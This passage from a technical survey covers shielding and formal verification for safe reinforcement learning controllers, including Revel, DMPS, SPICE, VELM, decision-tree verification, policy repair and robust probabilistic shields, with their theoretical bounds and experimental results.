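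A network might also head right from positive positions and left from negative ones. A single target would imitate it poorly, but splitting the positions at zero allows a separate target for each side, such as 0.3 for the positive side and −0.3 for the negative. With many state variables, a good imitation may need a large number of regions, and a second NeurIPS reviewer questioned whether the method would scale.

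### What interventions cost in theory

Revel has a regret bound like PROPEL's, with one more term. Compared with the best safe policy available to the algorithm, the average regret over T rounds is

O(σ · √(1/T + ε) + β + L · ζ)

The first two terms again cover the noise of the gradient estimates, the projection error and the bias. In the new term, ζ is the share of decisions in which the shield overrides the network, and L bounds how fast the return can change with the policy. The term arises because the update improves only the network. When the program acts, changing the network's output has no effect, so the estimated gradient is wrong there.

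In the earlier example for PROPEL, 100 rounds with a projection error of 0.01 gave a regret of 0.14. If L is 2 and the shield overrides 10% of decisions, the new term adds 0.2, and further rounds do not reduce it unless overrides become rarer. A larger invariant should lead to fewer overrides, which is the theoretical argument for relearning the shield. But the theorem does not prove that overrides become rarer, and its mirror descent analysis again relies on the convexity assumptions that PROPEL's programs violate.

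### Results on ten tasks

Anderson, Verma and colleagues tested Revel on ten control tasks, including mountain car, adaptive cruise control and robots that must avoid an obstacle. They compared it with DDPG and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations below a limit. Neither offers a worst-case guarantee, and each broke the safety rule on eight of the ten tasks. Revel can't break the rule as long as the worst-case model is correct.

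The evidence for relearning the shield is weaker. Revel outperformed a version that kept its first shield, but only on four tasks. The fixed shield did much better on mountain car, as the NeurIPS reviewer who had worried about imperfect imitation also pointed out, yet both versions presumably started with the same shield. Relearning is also slow, with shield construction taking most of the training time on all but two simple tasks.

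Revel's main limitations are that an expert must build the first shield by hand and write the worst-case model, and that its safety properties cover only a bounded time. Later methods remove some of these limitations, but they usually weaken the guarantee or require something else.

### Planning a better recovery

Model predictive shielding (MPS) checks actions by simulation at runtime, so it does not need to compute an invariant in advance. It simulates the network's proposed action and then a backup policy from the resulting state. If the backup policy can bring the system to a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill, MPS accepts the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

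*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness of this method. When a backup policy that only brakes stops a robot in front of an obstacle, the network proposes the same move again, and the robot stays there without learning how to get past.

Their version, DMPS, plans a recovery that also makes progress on the task. It searches for n actions followed by a final one that maximize

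r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

and considers only plans whose states all allow the backup policy to recover. The Q-function comes from the network's own training and estimates the rewards beyond the planning horizon. In return, the network learns from the planner's actions and receives a penalty whenever the shield rejects a proposal. With an ideal planner, the bound on the return lost during recoveries shrinks in proportion to γⁿ. For γ = 0.9, planning five steps further reduces it by 41%.

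On eight tasks with moving obstacles, DMPS intervened about 21 times per episode on average and MPS about 90 times. In one of the hardest tasks, a robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. MPS intervened 240 times per episode there and earned −0.9, while DMPS intervened 24 times and earned 13.0.

Banerjee and colleagues also ran Revel on five tasks that had no moving objects. They left Revel out of the other tasks because its worst-case model would have been hard to write for them. The table shows returns averaged over five training runs, and Revel's interventions per episode.

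| Task | DMPS | MPS | Revel | Revel's interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle beside the path | 32.7 | 8.6 | −41.6 | 4.0 |
| Obstacle in the path | 20.2 | −1.8 | 9.3 | 33.8 |
| Mountain car | 81.2 | 85.1 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| Road | 22.7 | 22.7 | 9.7 | 0.8 |
| Road, two dimensions | 24.0 | 24.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

Revel did worse than DMPS on all five tasks, but its runs varied widely, with standard deviations between 16 and 53. The comparison also provides little evidence about planned recoveries, because the DMPS and MPS shields almost never intervened on these tasks.

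DMPS replaces Revel's worst-case formula with a simulator, which can include moving obstacles but must be deterministic and perfectly accurate. Planning took 0.4 seconds per intervention in unoptimized Python, too slow for a controller that acts 50 times a second. Someone must still design the backup policy, which determines what the shield allows throughout training, so the set of recoverable states stays fixed even as DMPS relearns how to recover.

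### Shields built from learned models

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, an algorithm that learns a model from the transitions it observes and updates its shield whenever the model changes, so neither has to be built by hand. At each step, the shield works backwards from the safety rule to find which actions are safe according to the model.

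Suppose a car travels at 0.9 and must not exceed a speed of 1. Each step adds a tenth of the acceleration to the speed, along with a disturbance of up to 0.01. To stay within the limit for two steps, the accelerations a₀ and a₁ must satisfy

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1

0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

If the car can't brake, neither acceleration can be negative, and a₀ can be at most 0.8. If the network outputs an acceleration of 1, the shield replaces it with 0.8, the closest safe value.

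SPICE's shield can check only a few steps ahead because it uses a linear approximation of the learned model, which is accurate only near the current state. The first policy also runs without protection, because there is no model yet. SPICE and CPO each broke the safety rule on eight of Revel's ten tasks, but SPICE had 89% fewer violations on average. Its violations ranged from 2 on one obstacle task to 1,861 on the other. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious model written by an expert, which would protect the first policy but bring back some of the manual work.

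*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, by Wang and Zhu, extends the look-ahead to the whole task. Their algorithm, VELM, learns a model expressed in ordinary mathematical formulas and trains the network on it. It then distils the network into a controller with a different linear formula for each time step. For cart-pole over 200 steps, this controller has 1,000 parameters, but each step is simple enough for a verifier to follow all possible states to the end of the task.

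VELM distills the network into a controller by minimizing the difference between their actions plus λ times the largest amount by which any set of reachable states exceeds the safety limits. It increases λ until the violation disappears. Unlike Revel, whose boxes keep each intermediate program safe, VELM allows unsafe intermediate controllers and requires a proof only for the final one.

The reachable sets then form the shield. At step t, the network may act if all possible next states lie in the reachable set for step t + 1 or an earlier one. Otherwise, the linear controller takes over. Sets for later steps don't count because the proof from there covers fewer steps than the task has left.

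VELM took 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE during training. Its first policy ran without a shield, and after that policy it took almost no unsafe steps. The table shows how often each shield intervened.

| Task | VELM | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 12% | 81% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| Obstacle in the path | 26% | 34% |
| Molecular network | 49% | 79% |
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |

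Wang and Zhu attribute both unnecessary and missing interventions in SPICE to its linear approximation. A low intervention rate can therefore mean that the shield failed to intervene when it should have. The pendulum task may be an example, since SPICE broke the safety rule 1,211 times on it in the experiments reported in the SPICE paper.

VELM's proof depends on the accuracy of its learned model. If the true next state falls outside the model's range with probability δ at each step, the guarantee still holds after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. For δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, this bound is about 82%.

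Revel avoided verifying networks during training, but later work made such verification possible for some systems. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) trains a network that a verifier can check directly, gradually increasing the number of steps the proof must cover. This removes the need for a program that imitates the network, but the proof still covers only a finite number of steps.

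### One proof for every stage of learning

Revel's loop is slow because it repeats the proof. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, prove safety only once, with symbols in place of the unknown quantities. As measurements narrow the range of these quantities, the shield allows more actions and the proof remains valid.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point but whose brakes have an unknown strength. If the driver commands an acceleration u, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. (This φ is unrelated to Revel's invariant.) At speed v, the train can certainly stop within a distance of

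v² / (2 · (θ_low · B − φ_high))

where B is the strongest braking command, θ_low is a lower bound on θ and φ_high is an upper bound on φ. Take a train moving at 20 metres per second with B = 1. If θ is at least 0.5 and φ at most 0.1, the shield must reserve 500 metres for braking. Once measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, it needs only 235. The shield also adds the distance the train could cover before the next decision.

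The framework requires an invariant that can only grow as the bounds tighten, so that better information never causes a safe state to be reclassified as unsafe. The proof covers any number of control cycles, which removes Revel's time limit, but an expert has to write the model and complete the proof, possibly with an interactive proof assistant. The guarantee is also probabilistic, because noisy measurements can produce a wrong bound.

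### When the shield blocks its own evidence

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The algorithm counts transitions during training and calculates a range for each probability. Every 1,000 episodes, it builds a new shield from these ranges. The shield allows an action if, even in the worst case within the ranges, the agent can stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any that are almost as safe.

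A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action is safe. Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. The shield blocks the action, so the agent never tries it and the estimate never improves. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its decisions and choose among all actions at random. This provides the missing data but exposes the agent to danger.

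In one task, an agent earns rewards by visiting points near a gravity well and must not fall in. Without a shield, it earned 30.4 but was unsafe in 99% of episodes. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced unsafe episodes to 4.5% and the reward to 19.9. The adaptive shield was about as safe, at 3.9%, but the agent earned only 8.3 because the shield was computed without the true probabilities.

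Updating the shield more often does not always help. When an ant had to walk around a predator, updates every 250 episodes led to a reward of −10.7 and unsafe behaviour in 9.7% of episodes. With updates every 1,000 episodes, the figures were 5.3 and 4.5%. Each new shield effectively changes the environment, and in several tasks the reward dropped after an update and stayed lower until the agent adapted. In the gravity task, frequent updates did eliminate unsafe episodes, but the reward fell to −2.3.

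The look-ahead must also be long enough. In another task, the agent chooses between two roads that each take 100 steps, and the more rewarding one is dangerous. With a look-ahead of 75 steps, the agent was unsafe in 40% of episodes, but with 100 steps it was always safe. The method lists every state and has been tried only on tasks with at most 2,000 states.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield for continuous states that also grows with data. The algorithm separates growing the safe set from certifying it, and the last accepted shield filters the learner's actions. Like Revel, it needs an initial shield.

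### Training the backup policy too

In many of these methods, the only part still built by hand is the policy that takes over in an emergency. In *RECREG* (2026), a second network learns this role while the first learns the task. As this backup policy gets better at avoiding harm, the shield can certify more of the first network's actions. In *ProSh* (2025), a backup critic, which estimates the risk of each action, can also learn alongside the main policy. The shield adjusts the main policy's action probabilities before the agent draws an action.

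Neither method needs a hand-designed safe controller, but their guarantees depend on estimates that are least accurate at the start. *RECREG* acknowledges that the shield may wrongly allow unsafe actions early in training, which is also when the network is most likely to propose them.

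## How far the proofs reach and what to do when one fails

A tree that replaces its network runs without a shield, so engineers have to find and fix its faults before deployment. The SMT solver found a losing run for the simplified Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it.

The network that the tree learned from does not have this fault, so the fault came from the imitation. Bastani and colleagues had no practical way to verify the network, so they could not tell whether it has other faults.

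They studied the losing run and found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle is easy in a game, but the equivalent on a real machine would be new hardware. The extra test needs no new hardware, but a person had to work out where to put it, a step that later methods automate.

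### High returns and short proofs

Bastani and colleagues proved their cart-pole tree safe for 10 steps, which is 0.2 time units. The six near-perfect policies that König and colleagues could not verify for 200 steps can all be proved safe for that long. König and colleagues chose three of the six from 21 trees trained with VIPER and three from 32 policies trained with SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly by gradient descent. A state counted as unsafe if it would end the episode.

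The verifier could prove only 27 steps for one of the six policies before it reported a possible violation. Ranking the policies by return did not give the same order as ranking them by the number of steps the verifier could prove.

In simulations from 100 million random starts, 20 of the 21 VIPER trees failed within 200 steps, one of them from only 12 starts. A controller can therefore be proved safe for 10 steps and still drop the pole a few seconds later, even if its return is near-perfect.

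### Retraining from the states before a failure

König and colleagues use a failed proof to improve the tree. Their method, VESPA (Verifiable Symbolic Policy Adaptation), follows boxes of states forward until one contains an unsafe state. It then traces the unsafe part back to earlier states, retrains the tree from those states and verifies it again.

In the example of the point on a line, suppose the policy always moves right and the point starts between −0.2 and 0.2. After four steps the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.6, and the part above 0.5 is unsafe. Training from that part would be useless because the failure has already happened. VESPA records the actions that led to each box, so it can undo them one at a time. Undoing two rightward moves gives the positions from 0.3 to 0.4, where the point can still turn back.

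On cart-pole, VESPA goes back 10 steps. On mountain car, where the car must reach the hilltop within 200 steps, it goes back to the start, because any decision in the run could have made the car late.

Half of the new training episodes start in the traced-back regions, and the other half use ordinary starts so that retraining does not make the tree worse at handling them. Each region is equally likely to supply a start, whatever its size, so the tree trains on rare failures as much as on common ones. On cart-pole, reaching an unsafe state also carries a penalty of 100 points. VESPA keeps a retrained cart-pole tree only if the verifier can prove at least as many steps as before. On mountain car, the proof must cover a larger share of the starting positions than before.

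König and colleagues tested whether the counterexamples matter by running the same loop with ordinary starts only. This control still used the verifier to accept or reject each retrained tree. In the table, "≥" marks averages that include runs where the verifier ran out of memory, so the true number of safe steps may be higher.

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
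| Cart-pole, mean verified steps | 63.8 | ≥ 92.7 | ≥ 85.2 |
| Cart-pole, mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Cart-pole, runs out of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Mountain car, runs proved safe | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Retraining on counterexamples helped most in the early rounds. Cart-pole trees trained this way reached an average of 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, while the control needed ten rounds to get that far. After three rounds, they were ahead of the control in 26 of 48 paired runs and behind in 5. Later comparisons are less informative because more and more runs hit the memory limit.

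On mountain car, the control did almost as well, so much of the improvement must come from extra training and from the verifier's choice of which trees to keep. The 60 runs also started from only six policies, so the difference between 53 and 46 is modest evidence. The proofs are stronger than earlier ones for this task because they cover every starting position the environment allows, while related work had covered 15% to 30%.

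The safer cart-pole trees had lower returns. König and colleagues suggest this is because retraining episodes end at step 200, while returns are measured over 500 steps. The control had the same limit but its return fell much less, so training on counterexamples probably contributed too. The median return was still 492, so a minority of runs account for most of the loss.

None of the cart-pole trees passed the full 200 steps. König and colleagues had already excluded 13 trees because the verifier ran out of memory before reaching a result.

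### Why the verifier runs out of memory

Larger trees cut the boxes of states into more pieces. The SYMPOL trees are seven levels deep and can have up to 127 tests. The cart-pole tree that Schilling and colleagues proved safe forever has only two tests, and its proof depended on just two of the four state variables.

Precision is harder to gain with more state variables. A verifier can often avoid false alarms by starting from smaller boxes, but halving every side of a box gives 2 pieces with one variable, 16 with four and 65,536 with sixteen. In mountain car, the car always starts at rest, so König and colleagues only had to divide its starting position, which they split into 16,384 intervals. A typical verification took 23 seconds. Dividing all four cart-pole variables as finely would give about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes.

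A longer horizon means more cuts and more error. In a typical cart-pole step, the verifier's box is at most 0.02% wider than it needs to be, which is harmless until the extra width crosses a threshold. Suppose the point on a line can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0, where the one-test tree always moves it right. If the verifier's interval extends to 0.001, the verifier must also include a move to the left. That creates a false piece near −0.1, while the true states are now between 0 and 0.1. The error has grown from 0.001 to about 0.1, and the verifier must track the false piece from then on.

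To measure the effect, König and colleagues took the starting states behind a cart-pole tree's first violation, split them into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the small boxes stayed safe beyond the step where the violation had appeared, so that violation was a false alarm. Retraining on such counterexamples still helped, perhaps because they point to states where the tree has little room for error. False alarms were rare on mountain car. In a test with wider intervals, 98.6% of the intervals without a proof contained a real run that reached the hilltop too late or not at all.

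The number of steps depends on both how long the controller runs and how often it acts. For cart-pole, 200 steps cover only 4 time units. More frequent decisions usually improve control, but they make a proof over the same period harder. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, discuss this problem for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. In earlier analyses of that system, researchers could prove a smaller region safe when the controller acted more often.

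One solution is to treat the network as if it acted continuously. This involves dividing the state space into cells and replacing the network in each cell with a linear formula, plus a margin that covers the difference between the formula and the network. Standard tools for continuous motion can then analyse the result.

### Changing only the faulty decisions

Retraining can alter any part of a tree, including decisions that were already good. A more targeted repair requires first finding the decision that caused the failure, which the controller may have made well before the failure occurred.

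Suppose a car must never pass position 5. At each step it can keep its speed or reduce it by 1, and it then moves forward by its new speed. It starts at position 1 with speed 3. If it keeps its speed, it reaches position 4, and even braking then takes it to 6. If it brakes at every step instead, it moves to 3, then to 4, and stops there. The mistake is keeping its speed at position 1, although the car doesn't pass position 5 until two steps later.

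Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, call a decision a fault if it can lead from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where no policy can. Their method searches for unsafe runs by simulation, with chance events biased towards bad outcomes, and locates the faults in those runs. It then repairs the policy and repeats the search. When the search finds no new faults, a verifier checks the policy.

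The policies are tree ensembles, and the repair changes only the scores in the leaves. In the earlier example, three trees scored two actions (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5), so the second action won by 14 to 12. If that choice is a fault, the repair could lower the last score from 5 to 2.9, which reduces the second action's total to 11.9 and makes the first action win. An optimization program finds the smallest total change that corrects all known faults at once. If two faults reach the same leaves but need opposite corrections, the method adds a tree that separates them.

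The new score also applies in every other state that reaches the same leaf. A repair can correct similar faults that the search has not found, but it can also spoil good decisions. For comparison, Cascioli and colleagues tried adding a "penalty tree" for each fault, which changes the decision only in that state. The table shows the percentage of starting states from which the policy can become unsafe, and the percentage of runs that reach the goal.

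| Task | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, repaired | Unsafe, penalty trees | Goal, before | Goal, repaired | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus logistics, medium | 100 | 0 | 100 | 69.4 | 100 | yes |
| Truck, one-way road, long | 100 | 1.2 | 95.3 | 0 | 98.8 | no |
| Truck, icy two-way road, short | 100 | 0 | 99.2 | 17.2 | 13.8 | yes |
| Stacking eight blocks | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 91.8 | 37.3 | no |
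| Inverted pendulum | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 97.1 | 100 | no |
| Following a car | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 100 | no |

The penalty trees corrected the same faults but left most policies almost as unsafe as before, so the repairs work beyond the states used to make them. Avoiding failures usually also helped the policy reach its goal. Block stacking was the main exception, because the repaired policy sometimes kept cycling through the same states.

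Most repairs took seconds and added no trees, but for the logistics task in the table, the optimizer took 45 hours and added 19 trees to the original 20.

Cascioli and colleagues obtained a proof for six of their benchmarks, but the verifier ran out of memory on all three tasks with continuous variables. The repaired pendulum policy had no failures from 10,000 sampled starts, but a test that size would probably miss a fault as rare as the one König and colleagues found in cart-pole. Simulation was still good at finding faults. Without the verifier, the repair loop produced equally safe policies on every task except the icy two-way road, where 29.3% of starts remained unsafe until the verifier found another failing run.

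*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) starts the repair from a failed proof instead of a failed simulation. The controllers are neural networks that first reduce each sensor reading to a series of threshold tests, so the state space divides into boxes with one action each, as it does for a decision tree.

The ReachECO method follows sets of states forward until one of them may become unsafe, then looks for a better action there. If no action helps, it goes back one step and looks for one that allows two safe steps, and so on. For the car above, it would find no better action at position 4 and change the action at position 1. Different failures may require different actions in the same box, so a solver looks for one assignment of actions that fixes them all and stays close to the original policy, while the other boxes keep their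 actions.

In one task, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 boxes, which took 42 seconds, and could then prove the controller safe. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of those boxes. The violation may have been a rare failure or a false alarm, but getting a proof did not require knowing which.

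On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired five controllers in about 19 seconds each, and the proofs cover runs of any length. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. For these repairs, ReachECO was given only the set of collision states. Retraining with the same information produced no controller that was completely safe even in simulation, but those controllers were ordinary networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repair method. Two other retraining methods, which were also given every state from which a collision is unavoidable, did produce controllers that passed verification. One took about 25 seconds on average and the other took half an hour. With that same information, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed far fewer of the policy's decisions.

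Searching backwards is slow when a failure becomes unavoidable many steps before it happens. On a smaller version of the cruise-control task, repair and verification took 163 seconds when ReachECO was given only the collision states, and 3 seconds when it was also given every state from which a collision is unavoidable. A repair uses this information once, but a shield needs much the same information for as long as the system runs, to determine when to intervene.

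### What a proof about the tree says about the network

Verifying the tree but deploying the network would avoid the distillation gap, but the proof would then cover a policy that never runs. Its value would depend on how closely the tree and the network agree.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) measured how often decision trees choose the same actions as the networks they imitate. They trained networks for teams of drones that exchange messages while searching a 20 × 20 grid for three targets, then fitted a tree to each drone's network. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 98.2% of test states with three drones, 97.9% with five and 96.8% with seven. This accuracy depended on features the researchers designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used the raw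 observations instead matched only 78.2% of the actions.

PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events in a model, then analysed the trees. It calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision during an episode, below the 1% limit. The five-drone team met all five safety requirements and 16 of 18 requirements overall.

For the networks, Farooq and Iqbal derive the worst-case bound

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H · ε

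where H is the number of steps and ε is the rate of disagreement. The bound allows for the possibility that every disagreement leads to a collision. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, it gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To guarantee the 1% limit, the trees could disagree with the networks on only about one decision in 29,000.

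They therefore tested the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes. Drones collided in 0.2% of them, and the other safety figures they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees'. The chance of capturing all three targets was 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees. The safety figures may have matched more closely because only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells.

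The evidence for the networks' safety therefore comes from simulation, which can miss rare failures. Even the result for the trees is not a strict proof. PRISM analysed the drones in pairs and represented the rest of the team with statistics from 1,000 recorded runs, and Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that the resulting errors always overestimate the risk.

A tree can also differ from its network in states that affect the outcome. The Pong tree lost a game that its network did not, and the ensembles of Jain and colleagues avoided a wall that their network hit. Unless the conversion is exact, which Chang and colleagues achieved only for small networks, a proof about a tree supports deploying only the tree, not the network.

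### Whether trees are still easier to verify

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues could check the robustness of a tree's decision in seconds, while the network verifier Reluplex needed minutes or failed to finish. Network verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 current tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on each layer's output and splits the problem into smaller ones where these bounds are too loose. It runs on graphics processors and can handle large modern architectures, including transformers.

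These tools examine one decision at a time. A typical question is whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could choose to drive forward if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this kind of verification as the most mature part of the field. For such questions, the 2018 timings are no longer a good reason to prefer a tree.

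Rounding leaves some uncertainty, because many network verifiers assume exact arithmetic but the deployed network does not compute exactly. A network that passes a test by a tiny margin on one computer may fail it on another. The organizers of the 2026 competition changed their rules for this reason. A tool still gets full points for a counterexample whose output misses the failure condition by at most 0.0001, but that counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. König and colleagues avoid the problem in their tree verifier by rounding every bound outwards, so the proof also covers rounding errors.

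Proofs over many steps remain difficult for networks. Marzari and colleagues name the rapid growth of the state space as the main obstacle and also point to a lack of standard benchmarks. However, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a small shared collection of 12 benchmarks for networks in a closed loop, used to test four tools in the competition's eighth year.

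The systems in that collection show what researchers now consider a reasonable challenge. One network has five layers of 20 neurons and must keep a safe distance from the car in front for 5 seconds, which is 50 decisions. Another steers a simple vehicle for 50 decisions, starting from a region only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in angle and speed.

König and colleagues verified their cart-pole trees for more steps than that, from a region 0.1 wide in all four variables. But the systems are different, and neither competition includes trees, so there is no up-to-date equivalent of the 2018 comparison. The best evidence predates the latest network verifiers. Schilling and colleagues verified a quadrotor's tree much faster than others had verified its network, and Jain and colleagues found the same for most of their ensembles. Small trees probably still have an advantage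 over many steps, but it shrinks as the trees grow, since much of the computation comes from the environment and the horizon, which affect networks just as much.

Trees may not be the only controllers with this advantage. A tree is easy to follow because it takes the same action throughout a box of states. The networks of Kresse and colleagues do this too, and they learn by gradient descent without an oracle to imitate. In earlier work, Kresse and a colleague found that such networks perform about as well as ordinary ones, even on a simulated humanoid. The proofs have so far covered only systems with few variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as their most important remaining challenge.

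## What each approach must know about the environment

A proof about a tree and a shield's check of an action both use a model of how the environment responds, so neither is more reliable than that model. The methods described so far differ widely in what they require of the model.

| What the model supplies | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|
| The exact next state | Bastani and colleagues' proof for simplified Pong; König and colleagues' and Schilling and colleagues' proofs for trees; the simulator in DMPS |
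| An approximate next state, with no limit on the error | Bastani and colleagues' two cart-pole proofs; Farooq and Iqbal's analysis of drone teams |
| The next state, up to a disturbance of limited size | Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank, where inflow and outflow vary within known limits; VELM, which learns its model from data |
| A set that contains every possible next state | Revel; Jain and colleagues' model of the robot's distance sensors |

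Models lower in the table are generally easier to justify. The model in the second row is the weakest basis for a proof, because its error is of unknown size and could invalidate any conclusion about the real system. The assumptions behind probabilistic shields also vary in how easy they are to justify. Both the shields of Pranger and Könighofer and the shields of Heck and colleagues need exact transition probabilities, while the adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues needs only a list of the possible transitions.

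Researchers disagree about how limiting it is to require known dynamics. Bastani and colleagues consider the requirement reasonable because engineers know the dynamics of most real robots, even the walking robot ATLAS. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that it is seldom met in practice. Both views may be right about different things, since engineers usually know a robot's mechanics much better than the floor it walks on or the people around it.

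### How much error an invariant tolerates

The example of the point on a line shows that a proof can remain valid even when the model is wrong. With steps of 0.1, the intervals from −0.1 to 0.1 and from −0.3 to 0.3 are both invariants of the one-test tree.

Suppose the real step is 0.12. The point then moves from 0 to 0.12, outside the narrow interval, so that interval is no longer an invariant. In the wide interval, the left half moves to between −0.18 and 0.12, and the right half to between −0.12 and 0.18. The point never leaves, so the proof still works. In general, the interval from −c to c remains an invariant for any step up to c.

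The point is safe in both cases because the limit is 0.5. The narrow invariant describes its position more precisely but leaves no room for error.

A verifier can allow for the error in advance. If the model gives each step only as a range from 0.08 to 0.12, the verifier rejects the narrow interval and accepts the wide one. The same caution makes shields more restrictive. A shield that uses the whole safe range would have to block moves to the right above 0.38 instead of above 0.4.

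### Shields for uncertain probabilities

When the transition probabilities are unknown, one can estimate them from data and build a shield from the estimates, but errors in the estimates may make the shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, like Brorholt and colleagues, instead use a range for each probability and plan for the worst case.

Suppose an agent tries an action 100 times and never falls into the lava. The best single estimate of the risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. If a model has 1,000 such probabilities and all the intervals must be correct together with 95% confidence, each interval must be wider, and this one extends to 10%. After 10,000 tries without a fall, it extends to only 0.1%. No number of tries can prove that a fall is impossible, so the designer must supply either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for every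 transition that exists.

The shield enforces the limit through a risk budget. With each action, the policy also assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current one. In the earlier example with two equally likely rooms, the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the deadly door only on the left assigns 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. If the chance of going left is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst-case average is 0.6, which exceeds the limit. The policy can then assign at most 0.83 to the left room, so it may take the deadly door there at most 83% of the time.

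Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy that obeys it stays within the limit. They also prove that it is optimal, meaning that for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns the same return, apart from a small loss if the shield's risk estimates are inexact. Soundness requires a finite number of safety-relevant states. Optimality also requires that the history of these states and the actions determines the full history of the system.

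This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues that no shield can always enforce such a limit without ever interfering with an acceptable policy, because their shields observe only the policy's choices in the current run. Here, the shield also receives the policy's budgets, which show how much risk the policy could take in the other room.

When the ranges come from data, the guarantee has the same confidence level as the ranges, which was 95% in the experiments. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, and covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. The robust shields met the required safety level, and their rewards approached those of a shield with exact probabilities as the number of samples increased. Shields built from single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the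 safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the ranges so wide that no robust shield could meet the safety level.

The theorem is stronger evidence of safety than these tests, which used only 15 episodes for each of three training runs. A policy that causes harm in 1% of episodes would have a 64% chance of passing all 45. Collecting the data is also a problem because it requires trying every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The experiments used a simulator for this.

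### Learned dynamics and a backup policy

Systems with continuous states have too many transitions to count. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty is large where the model has little data.

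As in MPS, the shield checks that a backup policy could still recover after the network's action. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action only if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in a known invariant of the backup policy.

The risk adds up over the steps. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield allowed a risk of 0.0001 per step, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps is 90%. Across the ten tasks, the guaranteed probabilities ranged from 90% to 99%. These guarantees hold only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and its prediction errors are roughly normally distributed.

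The model learns from the shielded agent's experience. Violations occurred early in training, before the model had enough data, but by the end the measured safety rate was 100% on every task. The method scored 91.3 on mountain car, compared with 81.2 for DMPS, even though DMPS had the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances. On a version of cart-pole that rewards moving at a set speed, the method scored 30.7, compared with 65.1 for DMPS.

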